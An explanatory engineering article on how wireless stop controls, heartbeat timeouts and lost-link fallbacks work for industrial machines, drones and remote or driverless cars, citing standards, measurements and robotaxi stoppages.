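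The guidance's table permits these safety functions if the system verifies the signal. For an emergency stop, the device also needs additional hardware that includes one, such as a tablet holder with a physical red button. The text is stricter than the table because it forbids starting the machinery with any cableless control. A cautious manufacturer would follow the text and leave the main start to the wired panel, which the guidance requires anyway.

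The guidance also requires the device to show the state of the connection unambiguously. Only authorised devices may connect, and they may take control only through a deliberate action. A controlled stop on a phone can still be useful to an operator who is far from the panel, but the app should label it "stop" rather than "emergency stop".

In the Control Design article, Luiz Shida of IDEC suggests that a wireless system could operate a compliant emergency stop device from a distance, as a supplement to pressing it by hand. The device at the machine would keep its contacts and latch, and people nearby could still press it if the wireless system failed.

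### What the user must be able to tell

All these rules serve one general requirement, that a person reaching for a stop must be able to tell that it works and what it will stop. A wired button on a machine largely meets this requirement because of how it is built and where it is placed. A radio unit must reliably show that the machine is receiving its signal and clearly show which machine that is. If either indication is missing, a fixed button has to be available.

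Software has the same problem. A web page for supervising an AI agent may keep showing a stop button after losing its connection to the server, or may show the button for the wrong agent. In either case, pressing the button would not stop the agent causing trouble, just as the visitor's dead radio unit would not stop the machine.

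## How does a receiver decide that the link is lost, and how long may it wait?

The base station on the machine can only check whether each message from the operator's radio unit is genuine and measure the time since the last genuine one. When messages stop arriving, it cannot determine whether the cause is a dead battery, a steel rack blocking the signal or interference from another transmitter. If the checks on the messages are too lax, a corrupted message can keep the machine moving, and if the time limit is too short, the machine will stop repeatedly when nothing is wrong.

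IEC 62745 covers both the receiver's checks on the link and how long it may wait. The edition in force dates from 2017. National committees received a draft second edition in November 2025, and voting closed on 20 February 2026. The European version, planned for publication in June 2027, and the German text, dated December 2026, are both still drafts, so the second edition's details may change.

### What counts as a valid signal

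The operator's remote station sends its messages in packets that the standard calls frames. A frame typically contains an address code, the operator's commands and an error detection code. Take an overhead crane that an operator drives with a joystick, using a remote station that sends 20 frames a second. The base station on the crane handles each frame as follows:

1. **Address.** It compares the address code with its own and ignores frames meant for the crane next door.
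2. **Error check.** The remote station has calculated the error detection code from the rest of the frame. The base station repeats the calculation, and if interference has changed part of the frame, the two results almost always differ. The last digit of a book's ISBN catches typing mistakes in much the same way.
3. **Timer.** A frame that passes both tests is a "valid signal", and it restarts the timer.
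4. **Command.** The base station carries out whatever the frame contains, such as "travel north at half speed".

If the timer runs out before the next valid signal arrives, the base station puts its safety-related stop outputs into what the standard calls the OFF-state. These circuits connect the base station to the machine's own controls, and their OFF-state triggers the stop.

When the operator lets go of the joystick, the remote station keeps transmitting, but it sends neutral frames. A neutral frame contains no command that could start a hazardous movement, but the receiver counts it as a valid signal, so it serves only as a heartbeat. Without neutral frames, the crane would make a passive stop every time the operator let go of the joystick.

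Some remote stations stop transmitting after a period without commands. The 2017 edition allows this, but the remote station must first send neutral frames for a period that the manufacturer states, and the machine must then stop automatically. IEC warns that if this period is too short, the machine's main contactor (the heavy switch that feeds its motors) will open more often. The crane would then need a restart after every short pause in the work.

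The remote station must also stop transmitting if it detects an internal fault that could disable a safety function. The loss of signal makes the base station halt the machine, so the remote station does not have to send a fault message with electronics that may no longer work properly.

The operator can also end the transmission by hand. The standard requires a quick way to do this, such as a switch that cuts the transmitter's power or a battery that comes out without tools. If the stop button on the remote station jams, the operator can still stop the crane by pulling out the battery.

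### Four kinds of stop

The 2017 edition of IEC 62745 sorts the stops that a radio control can trigger into four kinds, which differ in who starts them, when they work and what the button looks like.

| Stop | What starts it | When it works | Colour of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control stop | The operator, for example by releasing the joystick | While the radio unit controls the machine | Black, white or grey |
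| General safe stop | The operator presses a latching button | While the radio unit controls the machine | Preferably black; red only without a yellow background |
| Emergency stop | The operator presses a latching emergency stop button | At all times | Red on yellow |
| Automatic stop | A detected fault, the end of transmission, or no valid signal within the timeout | While the radio unit controls the machine | None |

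A control stop is the ordinary way to end a movement, and it may or may not be safety-related. The other three stops are always safety-related, and each switches all the safety-related stop outputs to the OFF-state. The general safe stop is the "plain" stop button that Still recommended for crane remotes instead of one labelled as an emergency stop.

Every system must have an automatic stop and at least one safety-related stop that a person triggers on purpose. The automatic stop must be at least as reliable as any of the others. This is sensible because it is the only one of the four that works when something blocks the signal.

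The remote station can trigger a general safe stop by sending a stop command (an active stop) or by ceasing to transmit (a passive stop). IEC points out that the active stop can be quicker, because the base station doesn't have to wait for the timeout. If the remote station sends the command and then stops transmitting, the command usually stops the machine at once, and if the command is lost, the timeout stops the machine a little later. Cattron gives a typical response time of 320 milliseconds for its belt-worn unit.

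The draft requires at least SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, or PL c with Category 3. A hardware fault tolerance of 1 means that any one component can fail without disabling the function. Category 3, which is used with PL ratings, means much the same, but the system should also detect the fault where reasonably practicable. Designers usually meet either requirement with two channels that check each other.

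The 2017 edition, which is still in force, already requires SIL 1 or PL c for the stop functions and does not allow a single fault to disable them. The draft specifies the architecture and extends the requirement to the radio unit's other safety-related functions.

### Why a restored link must not restart the machine

Suppose the operator is pushing her joystick forward when the link fails and the crane stops. She keeps pushing because she doesn't know what has happened, while a colleague climbs up to look at the hook. Ten seconds later the signal returns, and the first frame to arrive contains the command "travel north". It has the right address and passes the error check. If the base station executed the command, the crane would suddenly move with the colleague beside the hook.

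The standard prevents this by requiring the base station to ignore all hazardous commands after an interruption until it has received a neutral frame. The remote station sends a neutral frame only when nobody is commanding a movement, so the operator has to release the joystick and push it again. The same rule applies when somebody switches the remote station on or changes its battery. A joystick jammed in the forward position also cannot start the crane, because it keeps the remote station from sending a neutral frame.

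Under IEC 62745, as under ISO 13850, the return of the signal or power must not clear a stop that somebody triggered with a latching button. IEC 62745 also prohibits any reset while the system still detects a fault. On some units, releasing the latched button also restores the radio link. According to the standard, such a unit may need a further reset action, because a single action would otherwise reconnect the machine and clear the stop.

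### How many corrupted frames may slip through?

Interference sometimes changes a frame but the error detection code still matches, so the base station accepts a message that nobody sent. The false message may restart the timer after the real link has failed, or it may contain a movement command. IEC limits how often this may happen, with the same numbers in both editions.

The general requirement covers all data that the radio control sends. The designer can meet it by showing that the probability of receiving a corrupted frame without detecting the error (R in the standard) is below 10⁻⁸. The calculation must assume that interference flips one bit in a thousand, unless the designer can prove that the link's error rate is lower.

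The alternative is to choose frames that differ enough from each other. The Hamming distance between two frames of equal length, which is the number of bits in which they differ, must be at least 4 or one twentieth of the number of bits in the frame, whichever is greater. A 100-bit frame therefore needs a distance of 5, so it takes at least five flipped bits to turn one proper frame into another. At the assumed error rate, about 9.5% of these frames would arrive with at least one wrong bit, but only about 7 in 100 million would have five or more, and few of those would match another proper frame.

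Safety-related functions must also satisfy a limit per hour:

**Λ = R × ν × b**

Here Λ is the expected number of undetected errors per hour, ν (nu) is the maximum number of safety-related messages per hour, and b is the maximum number of base stations listening. Λ must stay below 1% of the dangerous-failure rate the designer specified for the function. The other 99% is left for failures in relays, switches and electronics.

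For a stop function with a permitted dangerous-failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in a million hours, one percent of the permitted rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the remote station sends 10 frames a second to a single base station, ν is 36,000 and b is 1. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by 36,000 gives a limit for R of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per frame.

This is about 36,000 times stricter than the general limit of 10⁻⁸. Under the assumed interference, a system that only just met the general limit would accept a corrupted frame about once every 2,800 hours, or a little under four months of continuous operation. That is far too often for a stop function, though it would be acceptable for a joystick that adjusts the brightness of a lamp.

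Doubling the heartbeat rate to 20 frames a second halves the error probability allowed for each frame. About one more bit in a well-designed error detection code is enough to compensate, because each additional bit roughly halves the share of corrupted frames that the code fails to catch. Designers can therefore choose the heartbeat rate mainly for other reasons, such as battery life and the number of missed frames they want to tolerate.

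### How far the machine travels during the timeout

The error check discards any frame it finds damaged, so the timer keeps running as if no frame had arrived. The designer has to decide how long the receiver may go without a valid frame before it treats the link as lost. Under the 2017 edition of IEC 62745, as under IEC 60204-1, a risk assessment determines this timeout, and the manufacturer of the radio control must declare it. IEC adds that it "should not exceed 0,5 s". In standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so the designer can choose a longer timeout but would need a good reason.

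The reason for a limit is the distance that a machine covers before it stops. Besides the travel during the timeout and the braking distance, this includes a short delay at full speed while relays open and brakes engage. If v is the speed, T the timeout, t the delay and a the braking rate, the longest distance travelled after the last valid signal is:

**distance = v × (T + t) + v² ÷ (2 × a)**

A robot travelling at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, would need 1 metre to brake. If the brakes engage 0.1 seconds after the timeout expires, a timeout of 0.5 seconds adds 1.2 metres, for a total of 2.2 metres. With a timeout of 2 seconds, the total is 5.2 metres.

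Pressing the stop button while the link is working stops the robot in a much shorter distance. At 20 frames a second, the stop command leaves the remote station within 0.05 seconds, and the robot stops within about 1.3 metres if the radio transmission takes negligible time. The passive stop is the slower backup, and the designer has to base the safety distance on it because nobody knows in advance which kind of stop will happen.

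With the half-second timeout, the robot takes 1.6 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time, so they must be at least 4.6 metres apart when the last valid signal arrives.

Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. At 1 metre per second, the same robot with a 2-second timeout stops within 2.35 metres. The lower speed therefore makes up for almost all of the extra 1.5 seconds of waiting. Where the radio signal is poor, driving slowly may be a better solution than a short timeout.

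### How often does a working link trip the timer?

A short timeout shortens the stopping distance, but radio links lose frames even when they work normally. If the timeout is 0.5 seconds and the remote station sends 20 frames a second, the machine stops after missing ten frames in a row.

The simplest calculation assumes that each frame has the same probability p of being lost, whatever happened to the frame before it. A run of ten losses is counted each time one frame arrives and the next ten do not. The remote station sends 72,000 frames an hour, so the expected number of such runs per hour is 72,000 × (1 − p) × p¹⁰. If the link loses 5% of its frames, the expected number is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or one nuisance stop in roughly 17,000 years. At 50% loss, it is about 35 an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

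The table repeats the calculation for other timeouts and sets the results beside the stopping distance of the robot at 2 metres per second.

| Timeout | Frames missed in a row | Stopping distance | Nuisance stops per hour at 5% loss | At 20% loss | At 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 | 1.6 m | 0.4 | 92 | 2,250 |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 2.2 m | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.006 | 35 |
| 1 s | 20 | 3.2 m | Practically none | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
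| 2 s | 40 | 5.2 m | Practically none | Practically none | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

As the timeout gets longer, the distance travelled grows steadily and the number of nuisance stops falls sharply. Raising the timeout from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds adds 0.6 metres and, at 20% loss, cuts nuisance stops from 92 an hour to about one a week of continuous operation. Raising it from 1 to 2 seconds adds another 2 metres but barely reduces nuisance stops, except on a very bad link. On these figures, half a second is a good choice for most machines.

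However, the figures are based on the assumption that losses are independent. On a real factory floor, a frame is usually much more likely to be lost if the previous one was. When a worker steps behind a steel rack, the rack blocks every frame until she steps out again. A passing forklift or a burst of traffic from another transmitter has the same effect.

Losses that come in bursts can trip the timer far more often than independent losses with the same average. Suppose a link works perfectly except for one 1-second blackout every hour, an average loss of 0.03%. A half-second timeout would stop the machine every hour, although the formula for independent losses predicts no stops in the lifetime of the universe. If the same kind of blackout produced an average loss of 5%, there would be 180 stops an hour, whereas the independent calculation gave one in 17,000 years.

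Bursts also change which remedies work. Sending frames twice as often makes a run of independent losses much less likely to outlast the timeout, but during a blackout the additional frames are lost too. With 1-second blackouts, extending the timeout from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds prevents no stops, whereas extending it to 1.1 seconds prevents all of them. An engineer therefore has to measure how long the gaps in reception last where the machine will work, because the average loss rate, though easiest to obtain, is very little help in predicting their length.

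Some radio systems break up the bursts by changing frequency from one frame to the next. A transmitter that blocks one frequency then destroys only the frames sent on that frequency, and the losses look more like the independent ones in the table. Changing frequency does not help against a flat battery or a thick steel wall, which affect all frequencies.

Nuisance stops can also reduce safety. A crew whose crane stops every few minutes has a motive to lengthen the timeout, or to work without the radio unit and rely on the fixed buttons. If they do either, the short timeout leaves workers with less protection than a slightly longer one would have given them.

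### Delays measured over Wi-Fi and 5G

Purpose-built radio units use their own transmitters, but factory operators increasingly want to send stop signals over their existing Wi-Fi or 5G networks. Designers usually treat the network as a "black channel", assuming nothing about its reliability. The devices at each end add a safety protocol with its own error codes, sequence numbers and watchdog timer, so the receiver can detect missing or altered messages without relying on the network to be sound. The IEC draft allows designers to meet its data-transfer rules with suitable industrial protocols of this type.

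A black channel keeps a bad network from causing undetected errors, but the receiver still treats every late message as missing, so the network's delays limit how short the watchdog's timeout can be. In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) measured these delays on a test system that sent data from a wireless sensor through a gateway to an industrial controller. They connected the gateway to the controller by Ethernet cable, Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network in turn. On each network, they ran 10,000 message cycles for each of five security settings, in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were active.

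| Connection | Average delay, highest security setting | Longest delay in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 89.5 ms |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 61.4 ms |

Wi-Fi was almost as fast as the cable on average, but a few messages took more than ten times as long as the rest. 5G was slower nearly all the time but had no such outliers. Beuster and colleagues conclude that 5G is the better choice for safety functions, because engineers can set a shorter watchdog timeout without causing unnecessary shutdowns.

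The measurements support this for very short timeouts. A watchdog of 70 milliseconds would have tripped on Wi-Fi but not on 5G. With the half-second timeout of IEC 62745, neither network would have stopped the machine, since even the longest Wi-Fi delay was less than a fifth of that. The longest delay on Wi-Fi was 28 milliseconds longer than the longest on 5G, and a robot at 2 metres per second moves about 6 centimetres in that time. This difference matters little for a mobile robot with a radio stop button, but it could matter for a light curtain beside a fast press, where extra safety distance takes up floor space.

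The test was also short. At the system's cycle time of 50 milliseconds, 10,000 cycles take just over eight minutes, so the test would probably have missed an interruption that happens once a shift. The longest delay in those eight minutes is useful to know, but a network that has to run for years may have longer ones. Beuster and colleagues measured delays but did not report lost messages or count watchdog trips, and they leave tests under heavy network load to future work. They thank Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary and Ericsson, which both sell 5G networks, for their support.

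*Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time on a Private 5G* (2024) reports an earlier, longer test by the same group. Over 20 hours and 71,757 measurements, a message took an average of 20.4 milliseconds to cross the 5G network and return. The researchers also timed the full response, from when someone pressed a wireless emergency stop or interrupted a light barrier until the system acted. More than 99% of these responses took less than 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds.

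In the 2026 test, the safety protocol increased the average 5G delay from 15.4 to 27.0 milliseconds, because it sends a request and waits for a response in each cycle. Encryption added another 3.9 milliseconds on 5G but made no noticeable difference on Wi-Fi.

### Replayed and jammed signals

The formula for undetected errors covers random bit changes caused by interference, but not deliberate attacks. Under the definition in both editions of IEC 62745, a valid signal needs only the right address and a correct error check. An attacker with a cheap radio recorder can capture a frame that meets both conditions while the operator is driving the crane normally, and retransmit it later. The base station will accept the copy because it is identical to the original.

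This attack undermines stop on silence more than any fault does. If the battery in the operator's transmitter dies while someone is replaying old frames, the timer never runs out and the crane keeps going. The attacker can also jam the operator's stop command and send the base station recorded frames in which the button is not pressed.

Two additions to the frame prevent it, and a system needs both. A counter gives every frame a new number, so the base station can reject a frame whose number it has already received. A message authentication code is a second check value, which the remote station calculates using a secret key. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce the right value for a frame he has changed. The table shows how the base station treats three kinds of bad frame, depending on which checks it makes.

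| Checks in addition to the address | Frame damaged by interference | Recorded frame sent again | Frame altered by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error code | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Error code and counter | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Error code and authentication code | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Error code, counter and authentication code | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

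A counter alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying a recorded frame, because the attacker can change the number and recalculate the error code, which uses no secret. An authentication code alone doesn't stop this either, because the recorded frame already includes the correct code.

Even the full set does not detect an attacker who holds back every frame and gradually lengthens the delay, because the frames are still new, correctly numbered and properly authenticated. The operator's stop command would be held back with them and arrive late, perhaps by several seconds. To detect this, the base station has to send a request and time the response, as Boston Dynamics' robot does with its challenges. The request and response nearly doubled the 5G delay in the 2026 test, but they reveal messages that are authentic but old.

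The 2017 edition has no separate clause on cybersecurity, but the draft second edition adds one, 4.16, that covers these attacks. An annex sets out levels of protection against jamming and "record and replay", and grades how difficult it is to identify and track a radio control's signal. Purchasers could use these levels to compare products, much as safety engineers already compare SIL and PL grades.

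A separate European draft standard, prEN 50742, deals with the corruption of safety-related data and supports the new Machinery Regulation. Beuster and colleagues tested the practical effects of its security levels. On the wireless link to the sensors, the authentication code added only 0.36 milliseconds to the average delay, but the 4 bytes it added to every message had a greater effect. Their radio system could serve 8 devices on one track (a transmission channel that the devices share) with no safety protocol, 4 with the safety protocol, and 2 with the authentication code. A factory that wants authenticated stop signals from many devices may therefore need several times as many radio stations, or a slower heartbeat and therefore a longer timeout.

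No code in the frame protects against jamming, because a jammer can overpower the operator's signal without imitating it. Changing frequencies forces the attacker to block a wider band, but a strong enough transmitter will still succeed. For most machines the resulting nuisance stop is the least harmful outcome, although the owner loses production time. However, anyone with a jammer can stop the machine whenever he chooses, including when stopping is dangerous.

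## When is stopping the wrong response to a lost link?

Stop on silence suits only machines that can quickly reach a safe state without outside help. A conveyor qualifies because it halts in a second or two and can then safely stay stopped. If an airliner over the Atlantic shut down its engines whenever the radio failed, a flat battery or a jammer would cause an accident. Machines like this need a different planned response to a lost link, which engineers call a fallback.

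Cranes, drones, remotely driven cars and driverless cars lie between the conveyor and the airliner, and each needs a different response.

### A crane that keeps hold of its load

A radio-controlled crane carrying a steel beam is a similar case to the conveyor. The crane has to stop moving when it no longer receives valid signals, normally after a timeout of at most half a second. The beam stays up because springs close the hoist's brake when the power that holds it open goes off.

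The crane's safe state is to stop moving and keep holding the load. A crane with a hook can do this without a link or power. A lifting magnet needs power to hold its load, so a crane that uses one stays in a safe state only while the magnet has power.

Stopping is the right first response when a tower crane loses its link, but the crane may not stay safe if nobody follows up. When operators leave a tower crane for the night, they release the brake that stops the jib from turning, so that the jib can swing with the wind. If a lost signal locks that brake and nobody comes to release it, a storm could overload the crane.

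### A drone that cannot stop in the air

A quadcopter can hover, but this drains its battery, and a fixed-wing drone falls if it stops moving forward. Cutting the motors of either causes a crash. A drone therefore has to keep flying for a while after it loses its link, and the pilot has to decide before take-off what it will do.

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most non-recreational drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Section 107.19 makes the pilot responsible for ensuring that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason, but Part 107 does not prescribe a manoeuvre. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary for pilots and air traffic controllers defines a lost-link procedure as preprogrammed or predetermined measures that keep the flight safe. Under that definition, the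 flight must be terminated if the pilot cannot restore the link.

The European Union regulates the drone as a product. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, drones in classes C1, C2 and C3 must have a reliable and predictable method to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. Tethered drones in classes C2 and C3 are exempt. Neither the American nor the European rule sets a timeout.

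Pilots can choose from five basic procedures, each with its own danger.

| Procedure | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the planned route | The link may return beyond a hill, and other pilots can predict the drone's path | The drone flies on towards a hazard that only the pilot knew about |
| Loiter in one place | The interruption is short | The drone uses battery power that it needs to get home |
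| Return to the launch point | The pilot has kept a landing area clear | A crane or tree stands in the way, or the wind is too strong |
| Land at once | The battery is low and the ground below is open | There is water, traffic or a crowd below |
| Terminate the flight, for example by cutting the motors | The drone is out of control and heading for a populated area | The drone falls on somebody |

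A drone can combine these, for instance by loitering for a minute, then returning, and landing early if the battery runs low. The right order depends on conditions that change during the flight. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and loses its link 2 kilometres from the launch point needs 200 seconds to return in still air. Against a headwind of 6 metres per second, it advances at only 4 metres per second and needs 500 seconds. If it has power for 530 seconds, it can get home if it turns back immediately, but not if it loiters for a minute first. The drone has to do this calculation itself because the pilot can no longer reach it.

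Predictability also matters for other aircraft. A large drone with a transponder can transmit the code 7400 to signal to American air traffic controllers that its pilot has lost the link. The controllers cannot give the drone instructions, but if they know its lost-link procedure, they can direct other aircraft around it.

### A remotely driven car

The driver of a remotely driven car sits at a control station and watches the road on screens. When the link fails, nobody is controlling the car, as with the roadside mower under EU machinery law. The mower is usually safe once it stops on the bank, but the car may stop in the middle of a busy road.

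Germany has allowed remotely driven cars on public roads since 1 December 2025, in a trial that runs until 30 November 2030. The federal transport ministry's ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), requires the car to detect by itself that it has lost a data connection it needs for remote driving. The car must then be able to reach what the ordinance calls a minimal-risk state, without endangering other road users and without help from the driver.

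In this state, usually called a minimal risk condition in English, the car is stopped in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. The car must take account of the traffic and protect its occupants and everyone around it as far as possible. Braking hard in the fast lane therefore does not meet the definition if the car could have reached the hard shoulder.

Remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause of the stop. This is stricter than IEC 60204-1, which requires a deliberate restart but does not require anyone to find the cause. The stricter rule suits a car because a link that failed at one bend in the road may well fail again at the next.

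The ordinance sets no timeout for a broken link, but it does deal with a slow one. The time for the camera picture to reach the driver, plus the time for her command to reach the car, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. At 80 kilometres per hour, the highest speed allowed, the car travels 4.4 metres in that time. If the delay grows, she has to slow down until the car covers no more ground during the longer delay than it did before:

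**new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds**

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has to slow to 40. If the delay persists once the car has reached 40, repeating the calculation gives 32, and then about 26. A poor link gradually brings the car down to walking pace. If the link then fails completely, the car has much less speed to lose, which makes its fallback easier to carry out.

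### A driverless car

A driverless car steers itself with onboard computers and usually needs the link only for advice, so it can keep driving when the link fails. In this respect it resembles the weeding robot under EU machinery law. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle requires that it can operate without anyone actively controlling or monitoring it.

California revised its rules in 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For instance, an assistant might confirm that the car may pass a badly parked lorry. If the link fails, a car that uses only an assistant is unaffected until it next needs help.

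For cars in commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to monitor the car and its link continuously, using a redundant communications network. The manufacturer must also describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades, and who is responsible for what once the car has stopped. The earlier wording required a communication link but did not address its loss. The new wording does not require the car to stop or set a timeout.

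California defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Unlike the German definition, this does not cover where the car stops. A separate requirement partly makes up for this: the manufacturer must explain how the car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of its driving system, including how it moves a safe distance from the active lanes where practicable. The German definition is better because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be stable but unsafe.

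| System and rule | Response to a lost link | Time allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled crane, IEC 60204-1 and IEC 62745 | Stops moving and keeps hold of the load | Set by risk assessment; no more than 0.5 seconds recommended | The brake holds the load without power |
| Small drone, EU classes C1 to C3 | Recovers the link or ends the flight in a way that reduces harm | Not fixed | It cannot stay in the air for long |
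| Remotely driven car, German ordinance | Brings itself to a standstill in as safe a place as possible | Not fixed; the driver must slow down if the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds | Nobody is steering |
| Driverless car, California | The manufacturer chooses and must describe it | Not fixed | The car steers itself and uses the link for help |

### Fleets that stopped in traffic

On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 driverless Cruise cars halted in San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages obtained by WIRED. As many as 20 of them blocked part of the city centre, and some stood in pedestrian crossings. An eyewitness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) said the blockage lasted about two hours. Cruise had already lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May.

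Cruise recovered some of the cars remotely and sent staff to move others, according to S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours*. The cars that needed only remote help to move again probably still had working steering and brakes. They could perhaps have pulled over by themselves if Cruise had given them a fallback that did not depend on the server.

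A shared server can also make a nuisance stop more disruptive. Workers can walk around a single warehouse robot that has lost its link, but when a server fails, every car that depends on it may stop within seconds, and the company has to rescue them all through the traffic they are blocking.

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, as The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze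 mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes.

Stopping in traffic put the passengers at risk, although the police reported no injuries and said that passengers had been able to get out safely. GDN Online adds that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic. Wang (2026) writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

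The Wuhan case shows what happens when many cars share a fault and respond by stopping where they are. It is not evidence about lost links in particular, because the police suspected a "system failure" and the cause was still under investigation the next day. China afterwards suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

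### A working link with nobody free to answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion. By this account, the cars could reach the company but had to wait for a person to reply.

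Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost their link as well. A driver behind a stalled car can't tell whether it has lost its link or has a request waiting in a queue. A watchdog detects only the lost link, because heartbeats keep arriving on time while a request is queued and the timeout never expires.

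A backlog can build up quickly even if demand is only a little too high. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request for help, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening they receive 10 a minute and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 25 a minute, the queue grows by 5 every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block junctions and may cause other cars to ask for help.

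Adding staff or having the cars send fewer requests would shorten this queue, but better radio coverage would not. Each car also needs a second timer that starts when it sends a request. If the answer does not arrive before the timer runs out, the car should use its fallback, as it would if the link had failed.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This seems fair regarding the traffic lights, since the cars were programmed to handle dark signals. But the cars were also designed to wait in the road for confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests during a citywide power cut was foreseeable.

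During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later began a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. With that information, the cars should need less confirmation when the lights are out. However, the instruction to pull over depended on the kind of link that a larger disaster might destroy.

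Missy Cummings of George Mason University sees the outage as a reason to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California's revised rules partly do this. A manufacturer's safety case must cover the conditions that trigger a request for remote assistance and the response times. Police and firefighters must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds, and those staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an emergency worker move it. Companies testing cars without a driver will also have to report immobilised vehicles every month.

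### Choosing the fallback in advance

These cases support the design rule that **engineers must choose the fallback before the link fails, and the machine must be able to carry it out with its own equipment and without any link.** The design of the Cruise cars seems to have broken this rule, because losing a server left them waiting for help from the company that had lost contact with them.

The response chosen in advance can vary along the journey. A drone's flight plan can store a different landing place for each part of the route. A remotely driven car can keep track of the nearest spot where it could pull over. When the link fails, the car still has to check with its own sensors that no cyclist or parked van is in the way.

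The rule also applies to connections that engineers may not think of as links. A drone that returns to its launch point usually relies on satellite navigation, which a jammer may block along with the pilot's signal. A car may need a map from a distant server to find the next lay-by. The simplest way to find these dependencies is to cut every connection, including satellite navigation, during a test and see whether the machine still reaches its safe state.

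Machines using a fallback without a link cannot coordinate through a control centre, which is a serious limitation. Stanford CIS notes that some Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking other Waymo cars, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. If a hundred cars lose their link on the same street and all head for the same kerb, they may cause the jam that the fallback was meant to prevent. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting cars that can still drive safely leave the area before they park.

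### Can the fallback itself be trusted?

A car that pulls over by itself has to steer, judge gaps in the traffic and recognise a safe place to stop. It begins acting autonomously when the human can no longer correct it. The German ordinance strengthens the objection because it allows the fallback to use driving functions that do not meet the country's Road Traffic Act requirements for automated driving. The car may therefore have to drive itself briefly even though it could not be approved as a self-driving car. A brake is much simpler, and engineers can test it more thoroughly.

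However, the fallback has a much smaller task than driving across a city. From 80 kilometres per hour, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared stops a car in about 11 seconds and 125 metres. Even if it needs some extra distance to reach the hard shoulder, the car has to handle only a few hundred metres of road while slowing down. Engineers can test that manoeuvre thousands of times on the roads where the car will operate, and in Germany the authorities have to approve each operating area. The ordinance also requires an emergency braking system that is functionally separate from the fallback, so a car that misjudges a gap may still brake in time.

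Engineers can keep a plain stop, such as a car stopping in its lane, as a last resort in case the fallback fails. California requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to describe how the car makes a controlled stop if its driving system fails so badly that it cannot reach a minimal risk condition.

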